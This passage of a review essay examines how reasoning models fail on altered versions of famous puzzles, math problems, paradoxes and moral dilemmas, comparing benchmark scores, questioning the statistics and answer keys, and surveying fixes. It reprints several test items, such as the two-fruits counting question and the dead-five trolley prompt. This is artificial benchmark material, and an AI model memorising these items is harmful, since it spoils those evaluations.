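| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | 65.9 and 65.6 | 94.1 and 94.1 | 70.1 and 69.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0 and 50.6 | 80.0 and 97.3 | 66.2 and 51.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o and o3-mini | 58.6 and 39.2 | 89.1 and 62.5 | 63.6 and 59.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini | 58.6 and 29.5 | 89.1 and 39.8 | 63.6 and 56.4 |
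| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2 and 38.4 | 73.0 and 97.7 | 40.9 and 39.1 |

The two Qwen3 models show the effect most clearly. With thinking on, Qwen3-235B identified the changed condition in almost every run, more often than with thinking off. But it solved only 38.5% of those runs, about half its rate with thinking off, so its errors came mostly after it had identified the change.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, did better overall than Qwen2.5-32B, an older ordinary model from the same developer, because it perceived the condition in 98% of runs and Qwen2.5 did so in only 73%. QwQ's accuracy given perception was slightly lower, and Jang and colleagues rely mainly on that measure when they conclude that ordinary models do better. But it leaves out the runs in which a model failed to notice the condition, even though a user would still get a wrong answer in those runs. It may also compare the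 models on different puzzles, since Qwen2.5 may have noticed the condition mostly in easier ones. These problems make pass@1 the better measure of overall success.

The perception scores for OpenAI's models are also doubtful. About a quarter of o4-mini's correct puzzle answers came from runs that failed the perception check, though such runs would seldom end in a correct answer if the check worked perfectly. OpenAI hides the models' full reasoning, so the judge may have had only brief final answers to read.

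### Smaller losses in mathematics

On the altered mathematics problems, the Qwen3 models again lost the most. These are the pass@1 scores for most of the pairs, in percent:

| Model pair | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 43.4 and 29.6 | 47.1 and 30.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off and on | 42.7 and 20.8 | 53.5 and 23.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 50.7 and 46.7 | 36.0 and 32.0 |
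| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | 52.2 and 46.1 | 49.8 and 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 45.6 and 39.7 | 47.0 and 38.0 |
| ChatGPT-4o and o3-mini | 33.8 and 22.8 | 38.0 and 38.0 |
| ChatGPT-4o and o4-mini | 33.8 and 19.1 | 38.0 and 26.5 |

No reasoning model scored higher than its counterpart without reasoning training, but most of the differences are small for sets of 34 and 50 problems. The published margins, which look like standard errors, are 5 to 8 points for most of these scores. The lower scores of the Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek reasoning models could therefore be due to chance.

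The o4-mini scores match its scores at the lowest reasoning setting. At the highest setting, it scored 22.8% on the altered AIME problems and 38.5% on the altered MATH500 problems, where ChatGPT-4o scored about the same. o4-mini tended to do better when it reasoned more, unlike the Qwen3 models, which did better with thinking off.

### Three ways to lose a condition

Jang and colleagues read the faulty reasoning and identified three patterns. In *interpretation overload*, a model keeps looking for other readings of a clear condition and may switch between them partway through. For example, a model may decide that permanently infertile rabbits must be infertile for a limited time.

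In *input distrust*, a model assumes that the question contains an error, such as a typo or mistranslation, so it dismisses the altered condition and answers the question it thinks the user meant to ask. This can be reasonable when a real user has made a mistake, but every condition in ReasoningTrap is supposed to be intentional.

In *partial instruction attention*, a model uses only some of the conditions, typically the latest or most noticeable ones. This pattern can be hard to distinguish from the others. In one altered card game, Alice has to guess the color of the card about to be revealed, which she already knows is red. The expected number of correct guesses is 1, but reasoning models worked through a more complicated game with more cards. A model might do this because it missed a condition or because it treated one as false.

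Research on overthinking suggests why a model might abandon a correct reading. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models form a preliminary guess as soon as they read a question, and tend to keep rethinking when their later reasoning conflicts with it. On an altered puzzle, the guess could well be the answer to the famous version, so correct reasoning would create this conflict.

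In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly often found the correct solution to a simple puzzle early and then explored wrong ones. Another possible cause is how models choose a method. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that in models that learned to reason by imitation, the choice of strategy was related to irrelevant wording rather than the problem's structure. An altered puzzle keeps most of the original's wording, so such a model could easily choose the original's method. None of these studies tested the explanation on ReasoningTrap.

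### Cutting the thinking short

If long reasoning leads a model back to the familiar solution, stopping it earlier should help. The researchers tested this on Qwen3-32B. When its thinking reached a limit, they added a sentence saying that the user had little time and the model had to answer now. The low, medium and high limits were 2,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens for AIME problems, and 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 for MATH500 problems.

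In a separate experiment, they left the thinking at full length and added one of three hints. The hints told the model that the problem contained no typographical errors and that it must follow the instructions as written. The table gives pass@1 for both experiments, in percent:

| Condition | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit or hint | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
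| Low limit | 51.5 | 28.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 |
| Medium limit | 39.7 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 76.5 |
| High limit | 36.0 | 57.4 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| Hint 1 | 42.7 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |
| Hint 2 | 37.5 | 73.5 | 37.0 | 85.0 |
| Hint 3 | 36.0 | 69.9 | 32.0 | 87.0 |

The low limit raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems by 22 points but lowered it on the originals by 44. Accuracy on the originals fell less for MATH500, where they take less work to solve. Anyone using such a limit would have to know in advance which problems had been altered.

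Even the high limit seemed to help slightly on the altered problems. Some very long runs may have contained a correct answer that the model later abandoned. Others may never have reached an answer, and the added sentence would then have produced one without changing how the model treated the condition.

The hints look better than the researchers' discussion suggests. They stressed that the model still fell back on familiar reasoning, and it did get more than half of the altered problems wrong with every hint. But Hint 1 added 13 points on the altered AIME problems and 10 on the altered MATH500 problems, with no loss on the originals. That recovered nearly all of the points lost to thinking on AIME and a little over half of those lost on MATH500. The size of the gain is uncertain with so few problems, but a user who doesn't know which kind of problem is coming is clearly better off with the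 hint than with the low limit.

### Ten ideas and some wrong answers

Claude's 20-point drop on the puzzles is more than three standard errors by the published margins, and the Qwen3 drops are larger. But these margins apparently treat the 80 puzzles as independent. If a model handles all versions of a puzzle alike, such as those of the rabbit puzzle, the set is closer to ten independent questions than 80. If every version of a puzzle got the same result, a score near 60% would have a standard error of about 15 points instead of 4. Seeing the same drop in several models doesn't remove this problem, because they all answered the same puzzles.

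Some official answers are also wrong or questionable. One of the altered MATH500 problems that the researchers print asks for all real *x* such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, given that *x* is not 1. The official answer is 3 or −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3, and a model that gives only 3 is marked wrong.

An altered AIME problem assigns the numbers 1 to 9 to nine letters and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The added condition is that the first six letters stand for consecutive integers. The official solution uses 2 to 7, which gives a difference of 2 and a denominator of 1 × 8 × 9, or 1/36. Using 1 to 6 gives a smaller value:

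(1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4)/(7 × 8 × 9) = 6/504 = 1/84

A third problem asks for the least possible value of *a* + *b* when *b* can be any number greater than 1. No least value exists, because *b* can always be a little closer to 1, yet the official answer gives one. Three of the six altered mathematics problems printed as samples are therefore faulty. The samples may not be typical, but a model can be marked wrong for reasoning carefully when problems have errors like these, which is a serious flaw in a comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones.

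The puzzles have fewer technical traps, but some are open to interpretation. One describes a row of scrolls where the secret scroll's position is known, and asks for the fewest inspections needed to find it. The official answer is one, but a reader could fairly answer zero.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, removed near-duplicates and items with ambiguous or poorly defined answers, leaving 52 of the 84 mathematics problems and 33 of the 80 puzzles. On those puzzles, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 73.3%, about twice what the much larger Qwen3-32B had scored on the full set with thinking on. Because these are different models, the cleaning may not explain the higher score. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 still scored only 40% on the cleaned puzzles. Lee, Kim and Lee tested three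 models, all of them reasoning models, so they didn't check whether ordinary models keep their lead once the doubtful items are removed.

### Mixed effects of the training itself

To measure the effect of the training, Jang and colleagues also compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with reasoning models that other developers had trained from the same family. Here are some of the pass@1 scores, in percent:

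| Size | Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, ordinary | 24.6 | 20.3 |
| 1.5 billion | DeepScaleR | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| 1.5 billion | STILL-3 | 37.5 | 30.8 |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5, ordinary | 51.5 | 38.0 |
| 7 billion | OpenR1-Qwen | 47.1 | 39.5 |
| 7 billion | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0 | 40.5 |
| 7 billion | Eurus-PRIME | 40.4 | 42.4 |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5, ordinary | 45.8 | 40.9 |
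| 32 billion | Sky-T1-Preview | 52.2 | 44.6 |

Reasoning training helped the two smallest models on both sets. At 7 billion parameters, all three reasoning models did worse than the ordinary model on AIME and slightly better on MATH500. At 32 billion, Sky-T1 did somewhat better on both. These results don't support the claim, in a heading on the project's website, that various kinds of reinforcement learning worsen the problem.

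Some of the models that lost the most were built for tasks other than solving problems. ThinkPRM's developers, for example, trained it to judge whether the steps in a solution were correct. It scored 29.0% on the altered AIME problems, compared with 48.5% for the ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

Among the ordinary Qwen2.5 models, accuracy on the altered problems rose sharply from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, then changed little up to 32 billion. Increasing size beyond 7 billion therefore didn't reduce the error much, but it didn't clearly make it worse either.

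### Opposite results in 2026

A larger set of altered science problems gave the opposite result from the Qwen3 comparisons. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) changed one condition in each of 67 textbook problems about the atmosphere so that the usual method no longer worked. The models had to write a program to calculate the answer.

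One altered problem replaces an "east wind", which blows from the east, with an "eastward wind", which blows toward the east. The air gets 5°C warmer every 100 kilometers to the east, so the wind of 20 meters per second now brings colder air, and the temperature changes by −0.001°C per second. In 8 of 27 runs, models answered +0.001, the value the usual solution gives.

The researchers tested four models with reasoning off and on. The last column gives the share of altered problems that a model failed even though it had solved the original. All figures are percentages, with the reasoning-off result first.

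| Model | Originals | Altered versions | Failed after solving the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.5 and 98.0 | 88.6 and 96.0 | 7 and 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 81.6 and 90.5 | 72.6 and 87.1 | 21 and 6 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 83.1 and 88.1 | 73.1 and 82.1 | 21 and 11 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 66.7 and 85.1 | 57.2 and 64.7 | 36 and 29 |

Reasoning helped every model on both kinds of problem. There were only 67 altered problems, so the drop in GPT-5.5's error rate from 7% to 3% amounts to two or three problems, but DeepSeek's drop is much larger. The models were newer than those in ReasoningTrap, so their developers may have partly fixed the weakness it found.

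The task may matter as much as the models' age. An altered atmospheric problem still needs a calculation, often a harder one than the original, so extra reasoning can help. The infertile rabbits puzzle requires no calculation once a model takes the infertility into account. Textbook exercises are also less famous than the Fibonacci rabbits, and their usual solutions may be easier to override.

Programming offers some support for this distinction between reasoning well and reading the question correctly. In *IndustryCode* (2026), turning on thinking in Doubao-1.6 cut the rate of reasoning failures from 11.8% to 0.8% but raised the rate of misinterpreted problems from 15.0% to 30.4%. Thinking can also hurt when no famous text is involved. On tasks about individual characters, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy in one setting and made almost no difference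 to Gemma4-31B on four easy tasks. But on problems with many valid solutions, *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models with long chains of thought were better than those with short ones at correcting errors and finding new answers.

### A newer model can gain while thinking costs it points

The losses in ReasoningTrap are consistent with the gains that Malek and colleagues and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found for models such as o1 and o3. Those two studies mostly compared different models, often from different generations. A new generation can improve enough to beat the old one even if thinking lowers its accuracy somewhat.

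Three puzzle scores from Jang and colleagues show how this can happen. The older ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 30.2%. Its successor, Qwen3-32B, scored 37.2% with thinking on and 67.7% with thinking off. The new model with thinking on therefore scored 7 points higher than the old one, but turning thinking on in the new model, which isolates the effect of thinking, lowered its score by more than 30 points.

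Reasoning training, rather than better ordinary training, may explain the 37-point gain between the two generations without thinking. It may have helped Qwen3-32B even with thinking mode off, as it may have helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest puzzle score in ReasoningTrap with thinking off. Reasoning training could make a model better at altered puzzles while long thinking makes it worse. Testing this would require an otherwise identical version of Qwen3-32B without the reasoning training.

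Even comparisons within a single model give conflicting results. On the Chinese school problems from Yan and colleagues, thinking changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by only 2 points, and R1 did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3. In ReasoningTrap, R1 did slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3, and thinking made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash on the puzzles. The large losses were in Qwen3 and, on the puzzles, Claude. These losses are good evidence that thinking can make memorized-answer errors more common in some models, but not that it generally does.

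### Attempts to fix the problem

A short warning is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't work for every model. Lee and colleagues told models that the question contained an unusual condition and that they should not overinterpret it. On the cleaned set of altered mathematics problems, this raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score from 56.5% to 67.7%. Its score on the ordinary 2025 AIME problems also rose. The 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 did not improve on either set.

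The researchers' method detects sudden jumps in a model's internal activity as it reasons. If the direction of change has also reversed, the method inserts a sentence into the chain of thought, either an instruction to check that the new direction fits the text or a warning that the model is going in circles. Without further training, this raised accuracy by 2 to 7 points on the altered mathematics problems and by 3 to 9 points on the 33 altered puzzles, where one puzzle is worth about 3 points.

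Stopping at such a jump worked much less well. When the distilled 7-billion-parameter model had to answer as soon as a jump coincided with high confidence in the next word, its accuracy on the altered mathematics problems fell from 48.1% to 33.1%. Short thinking had helped Qwen3-32B on the larger set, so the benefit of shorter reasoning evidently depends on the model or on where the reasoning stops.

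*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) instead uses a separately trained detector to predict where the reasoning has gone wrong. The method cuts off everything after that point and restarts the model, with more randomness if the error looks hard to escape. This improved results on difficult mathematics and science questions without retraining the main model. Those questions are not altered versions of well-known problems, so the detector might miss a familiar solution that looks sound at every step.

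Retraining has had limited success on a related problem. *ReasonIF* (2026) tested whether models follow instructions about how to reason. Training on synthetic examples raised the score of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B from 0.11 to 0.27, but the model still didn't follow most of the instructions.

The choice of training examples may limit what reinforcement learning can fix. *Select and Improve* (2026) first taught models to solve arithmetic problems by working forward, working backward, or both. Reinforcement learning then improved the models taught both strategies on every type of problem, but models that knew only one stopped improving on the harder problems because they had no alternative to select. By analogy, rewarding correct answers to altered puzzles might achieve little unless the model already sometimes accepts a strange condition and stops there. A proper test would train a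 model on some puzzle ideas and then try it on the original and altered versions of others.

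## 2025: what longer thinking does

Turning thinking on made some models worse at altered puzzles, but an on-off comparison doesn't measure the effect of thinking longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (July 2025), by a team from the Anthropic Fellows Program and several other institutions, varied how long nine reasoning models thought. On simple counting questions with irrelevant mathematics in the prompt, some models did worse the longer they thought. The team also wrote questions that imitate famous paradoxes but have trivial answers, so these questions count as trivialized versions in the sense used here.

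### Requested length and natural length

In the first setup, *controlled overthinking*, the prompt specifies how much the model should think. Claude and the open models were given a budget of anywhere from 0 to as many as 16,384 tokens, along with a phrase such as "think harder" and an instruction to use the whole budget. OpenAI's models don't accept a token budget, so the researchers used their low, medium and high settings. No model followed its budget exactly, but all wrote more when asked for more. The researchers averaged accuracy across all answers with the same requested budget.

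The prompt for the second setup, *natural overthinking*, asks for step-by-step analysis without mentioning length. Each model answered every question five times, and the answers naturally varied in length. The researchers ranked each set of five from shortest to longest, then calculated the accuracy at each rank. Each rank includes one answer to every question, so the long answers don't come mainly from the hard questions.

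### Two fruits and a 61% probability

In a typical counting question, you have an apple and an orange, a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange, and the task is to count the fruits. The answer to all 2,500 questions in the set is two. Each question contains one to five distractors like the riddle.

Claude Opus 4 got nearly 100% right with little or no thinking and about 85–90% with long thinking, in both setups. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop. On questions with five distractors, its accuracy was 70% in its shortest natural answers and 30% in its longest. But R1 showed no clear decline when the researchers requested more thinking, and several other models also behaved differently in the two setups:

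| Model | With larger requested budgets | In longer natural answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | worse | worse |
| o3-mini and o3 | about the same | about the same |
| o4-mini | better with several distractors | worse with several distractors |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | better at first, then level | worse |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no clear trend | much worse |

One of Opus 4's answers shows how the error can develop. In the question, someone has a board game and a video game. There is a 13% chance that the games are imported, and the total is unlikely to exceed 38 and is probably even. With thinking turned off, Opus 4 answered two. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it considered two more than once but kept returning to the idea that such precise percentages must mean something. It answered 26, because 13 × 2 is an even number below 38.

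Distracting snippets of Python code lowered Opus 4's accuracy to about 80% when the prompt requested long thinking. Distracting remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or what other language models would answer lowered accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points in the three models tested with them. A distractor apparently has to look like something the model could use in the calculation to lower accuracy much.

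The original distractors came from templates and can sound artificial. The published version of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, from December 2025, added 200 questions with more natural distractors, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 still did worse with larger reasoning budgets, so the artificial wording was not the whole cause.

### Thinking too long, or being confused

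A commenter on a LessWrong forum post about *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* suggested that a model confused by a question may both think for longer and answer wrongly, without the extra thinking causing the error. The commenter raised this objection to the requested budgets, but there the researchers chose how much thinking to ask for and averaged all the answers, whether or not the model was confused. The objection is much stronger against the natural setup, where confusion could easily determine which of the five answers is longest.

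Results on another task support the reader's explanation. The researchers also used 200 *zebra puzzles*, which require combining dozens of clues to work out, for example, which of eight people in a row supports a certain football team. With larger requested budgets, the three Claude models and o3-mini generally improved, and the other five had no consistent trend. In the natural setup, though, all nine models did worse in their longer answers. If extra thinking were itself harmful on these puzzles, requesting more of it should have lowered scores too.

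The researchers instead think a requested budget may keep a model's reasoning more disciplined, and that without one it is more likely to wander. In the longest answers they read from models without a budget, the models tested many unnecessary arrangements and questioned deductions they had already made. This also fits the other explanation, since a confused model would do the same. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites similar evidence from hard problems, including competition mathematics, where wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones and switched between lines of thought far more often.

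The requested budgets therefore give the best evidence that longer thinking causes errors. On the counting questions with mathematical distractors, only the Claude models clearly did worse as the budget grew, and the instruction to use every token might have suggested to them that the question was difficult. To check this, the researchers ran a third setup in which they gave the models a budget but told them they needn't use it all. The Claude models still did worse with larger budgets.

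Longer thinking also made Opus 4 worse at predicting students' grades from their habits. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.30 with the real grades without thinking, and 0.14 with the largest thinking budget. With more thinking, the model relied less on study hours, the best predictor in the data, and more on sleep and stress. When the prompt included 16 students with their actual grades, the correlation stayed above 0.6 at every budget. This task contains no famous text, so longer thinking can do harm even when there is no memorized answer to return to.

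### A birthday paradox with one room

In the birthday paradox, a group of 23 people has a 50.7% chance of including two who share a birthday. The researchers instead describe a room of *n* people with a 50.7% chance of a shared birthday and ask how many rooms there are. The answer is one, because the text mentions a single room, and a model that answers 23 has solved the original problem. According to the researchers, Google DeepMind used a question like this on a recruitment page in February 2025 to catch applicants who relied on language models.

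The set has 812 questions that imitate famous problems such as the birthday paradox and Sleeping Beauty. In the Sleeping Beauty thought experiment, a woman wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and must judge the probability of heads. Of the 812 questions, 92 contain only the imitation, and the rest add one, three, five or seven mathematical distractors, with 180 questions for each number.

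Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate as their thinking got longer, whether the researchers requested the length or the models chose it. The results for this task are graphed without exact percentages. The models usually began by naming the paradox they recognized, then attempted its complicated solution even though the question was trivial. This is a memorized-answer error, and a long chain of thought lets the model carry out the whole memorized method. Models made the same kind of error on ReasoningTrap's puzzle about infertile rabbits.

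The appendix covers the other models, but its captions label the distractors as code snippets, so parts of the captions appear to come from the Python task. According to the captions, Qwen3-32B improves with longer thinking and QwQ-32B gets worse, especially with fewer distractors. If they are right about Qwen3-32B, the result contrasts sharply with ReasoningTrap, where turning thinking on lowered the same model's score on altered puzzles by 30 points. A weakness on one set of altered puzzles may therefore not appear on another.

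### Why more distractors helped o3

More distractors generally made the ordinary counting questions harder, but they tended to raise accuracy on the paradox questions when the researchers set the budget, with o3 benefiting most. The paradox result seems backwards, because seven irrelevant statements should make a question harder.

According to the researchers, the distractors hide the paradox. When a text closely resembles the birthday paradox, o3 applies the complicated solution. When the same text is mixed in with other statements, o3 no longer recognizes it and answers the simple question at the end. o3 was almost perfect on the ordinary counting questions, so difficulty with counting or with irrelevant numbers can't explain its poor results on the undisguised paradoxes.

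This finding is about recognition rather than thinking length. It comes from comparing questions with different numbers of distractors. Accuracy on the paradox questions stayed fairly stable for o3 as its natural answers got longer, so o3 can wrongly give a memorized answer without thinking for an unusually long time. In Opus 4 and R1, familiar text and long thinking together seem to reduce accuracy.

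Malek and colleagues tested recognition more directly by rewording their trivialized puzzles, and o3 gained only 5 points, too few to distinguish from chance. It may have gained less than on the paradox questions, where it clearly improved, because many of these puzzles still need some working out, while the answer to a paradox question is a number that the text nearly states.

The explanation for o3 is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning. A prompt full of irrelevant statements might also look like a test of attention, which would lead a model to read the final question more carefully. The researchers also wrote 92 questions without distractors and 180 at each other level, so the groups may contain different proportions of easy and hard paradoxes. Rewording the questions without adding anything would have separated these possibilities.

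The test also lacks the original paradoxes as a control. A shorter thinking budget might make Opus 4 worse at real probability problems, as it made Qwen3-32B worse at the original problems in ReasoningTrap. The paradox results alone therefore don't show that less thinking is the better setting.

### The memo trap on reasoning models

The team also reran nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, with requested budgets. These are tasks on which larger ordinary models had done worse, so they are a natural place to look for harm from longer thinking. There was little of it:

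| Task | Effect of longer thinking |
|---|---|
| Memo Trap | o3 and o4-mini improved. Sonnet 4 dropped when thinking came on, then stayed level |
| Resisting Correction | All three improved |
| Redefine | Sonnet 4 improved, the others changed little |
| Modus Tollens | All three stayed above 98% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Sonnet 4 improved |
| NeQA and Into the Unknown | No clear change |
| Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra | Little change, with most models nearly perfect |

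The memo-trap results for Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models conflict less than they seem to, because thinking can't be turned off in the OpenAI models. Their results start at the low setting and so omit the change from no thinking to thinking, which is where Sonnet 4 got worse. The researchers plotted the results without listing percentages, so the size of Sonnet 4's drop is unclear.

Standard arithmetic tests also showed no strong trend, even one that adds irrelevant information to grade-school word problems. But the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on these tests, fewer than on the counting questions, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of very long thinking.

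### Harm from size and harm from length

The researchers conclude that the tasks that expose weaknesses in larger models exploit different faults from those that expose weaknesses in longer thinking. The details of the tasks make this plausible. McKenzie and colleagues attributed memo-trap errors to a strong prior, which can produce the familiar ending before any reasoning. Writing out a chain of thought gives the model a chance to restate the instruction, which probably contributed to the rise in PaLM's memo-trap score when it did so.

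On the counting questions, models tend to get the right answer immediately, then change it as they keep reasoning. The prompt contains numbers that seem important, and each additional paragraph of reasoning is another chance to use them in a wrong answer. The memo trap has much less distracting material, and once a model has identified that the saying should end in "heavy", there is little left to calculate.

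The paradox questions combine the two faults. Familiar text triggers a memorized solution, as in the memo trap, and long reasoning gives the model time to apply it. The remedies can therefore conflict, because more thinking may help a model detect that its first response came from memory, but may also lead it to abandon a correct first response.

The prize tasks don't prove that the faults are separate, however. Three models is a small sample, and a model that scores close to 100% at every budget leaves little room to see an effect. The tasks had also been public since at least 2023, so the newer models may have seen them in training. The study also didn't measure the effect of size properly. The researchers suggest that larger models may be more easily distracted when they think for longer, because R1 declined more than Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B in the natural setup. But R1 comes from a different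 developer, and they ran it in a compressed 4-bit form, so its size may not explain the difference.

### Overthinking in later studies

Much of the research in 2026 measures how long models keep going after they reach an answer. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) gives an extreme example, a question asking for 1 raised to the power 2^235,423,523, which is 1 whatever the exponent. Even a model using a method meant to reduce overthinking began by explaining what powers are and commenting on the size of the exponent.

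*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) took trial answers from five reasoning models at each step of their reasoning on five benchmarks. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the first step at which the trial answer matched the final one. This measures wasted computation. It can't show how often thinking does harm, because a correct answer that the model later abandons doesn't match the final answer and so isn't counted.

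Zhou, Ling and colleagues looked directly for abandoned answers in *When More Thinking Hurts*. They found that additional tokens helped much less at high budgets, and that longer reasoning was associated with abandoning correct answers. Opus 4 did this with the two games, but the same objection about confusion applies to this association.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) gives figures for both waste and harm in six open models. Each model lost between 5.6 and 13.4 percentage points of accuracy to overthinking, averaged over four groups of benchmarks. Overthinking was most common on the MATH problems, at 78.8%, but lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points there. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it was less common, at 61.4%, but lowered accuracy by 17 points. Because unnecessary thinking did more damage on the hard questions,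 the losses on two fruits look unusual. Long thinking probably does little harm on an easy question unless the question contains something misleading, such as a suspicious percentage or a famous paradox.

Two other findings suggest that training could reduce the problem. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that a model's internal activity contains information about whether its answer is correct, but that the model makes poor use of it to stop early. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports training a model to answer questions about sound, with rewards for the quality of its reasoning as well as its answers. Longer reasoning then raised the model's accuracy, to a peak of 76.5%, whereas it had given no clear benefit after ordinary reinforcement learning. With an added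 penalty for overthinking, accuracy peaked at 77.1% with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. Opus 4's chains are much longer, so the method might not work as well there.

Newer models that choose how long to think could avoid the problem by spending only a few tokens on an easy question. *The Deterministic Horizon* cites research in which the best length gets shorter as models become more capable, so such models would have to learn to think less about the same question. None of these later studies reran the counting or paradox questions on the leading models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from the natural setup in 2025, where models also chose how long to think. Being free to stop early did not by itself ensure that they stopped in time, since seven of the nine were less accurate in their longer answers to the counting questions.

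## 2024–2026: altered moral dilemmas across model generations

An altered puzzle usually has one correct answer, so a memorized-answer error is easy to identify. Moral dilemmas are harder to score because people disagree about the originals, so a model can take either side without making a mistake. In the original trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it to a side track, where it would kill one. *Utilitarians*, who judge an action by how much good it does overall, generally favor pulling the lever. *Deontologists*, who think some actions are wrong even if they have the best results, may object to killing the one person.

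### Five people who are already dead

In the trolley prompt from *Misguided Attention*, the five people on the main track are already dead and the one on the side track is alive. Pulling the lever would kill one person and save nobody, so both sides of the usual trolley debate should agree not to pull it. The 2024 notes by cpldcpu list only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo as having solved the prompt. They record no reasoning model's answer, so they can't show whether reasoning training helped.

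The verdict alone is not enough to score an answer. A model might refuse to pull the lever because it is wrong to kill one person to save five. That is a familiar objection to the original, and it overlooks the fact that nobody can save the five. The verdict is right, but the reasoning is a memorized-answer error. Asking the original question as well helps to separate the possibilities:

| Original | Five dead people | Likely explanation |
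|---|---|---|
| Pull | Pull | The model ignored the change |
| Pull | Don't pull | The change affected the verdict |
| Don't pull | Don't pull | Unclear without the model's reasons |
| Arguments for both sides, no verdict | The same arguments | Reasonable for the original, a memorized-answer error on the altered version |

A grader therefore needs to record a model's reasons separately from its verdict. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) does this for trolley problems, listing each consideration in a model's reasoning as well as its decision, because a model can reach an acceptable decision through bad reasoning. For the dead-people prompt, a grader would check whether the reasoning includes the fact that pulling the lever saves no one.

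### Blood transfusions and surgeons

In *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (npj Digital Medicine, July 2025), Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang tested several commercial models on lateral-thinking puzzles and slightly changed medical ethics cases, according to Mount Sinai, the New York health system where Nadkarni and Klang work. At least one was a reasoning model, since a passage from the study quoted in MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025) names o1 as an example of a model with "subtle blind spots".

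In one well-known case, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child, and the doctors must decide whether to override them. In the altered version, the parents have already consented, but many models still recommended overriding the refusal. This answer is wrong regardless of one's view on parents' rights, because there is no refusal to override.

The study also included an altered version of the surgeon riddle. In the original, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and the riddle is famous for exposing the assumption that surgeons are men. The altered version states that the surgeon is the boy's father, but some models still answered that she must be his mother. Training against gender stereotypes might contribute to this error, along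 with memory of the riddle, but the example can't separate the two causes.

Models had made the same mistake a year earlier, in 2024. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper about whether language models have minds, cites an example from that year. It describes models that answered "mother" even when the riddle said the mother was the parent who had died, or emphasized that the surgeon was male. These reports don't measure how often models made the mistake, so they don't establish whether it became rarer as reasoning models arrived.

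The same paper compares the error to the *Moses illusion* in people. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although the ark was Noah's. People may fail the altered surgeon riddle less often than models do, but they also sometimes answer from a familiar association without checking the question. The paper uses this comparison to argue that such failures don't prove models can't reason.

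There is very little evidence on altered moral dilemmas compared with the research on puzzles, such as Malek and colleagues' test of 97 puzzle pairs. For altered dilemmas with a clear answer, there are informal notes on one trolley prompt and a medical study whose public summary gives examples but no error rates. Neither gives results for a model pair. The larger studies of moral judgment mostly use dilemmas without an agreed answer, so they can measure how reasoning changes a model's verdicts but not whether it reduces errors from memorized answers.

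### The supposed utilitarian turn

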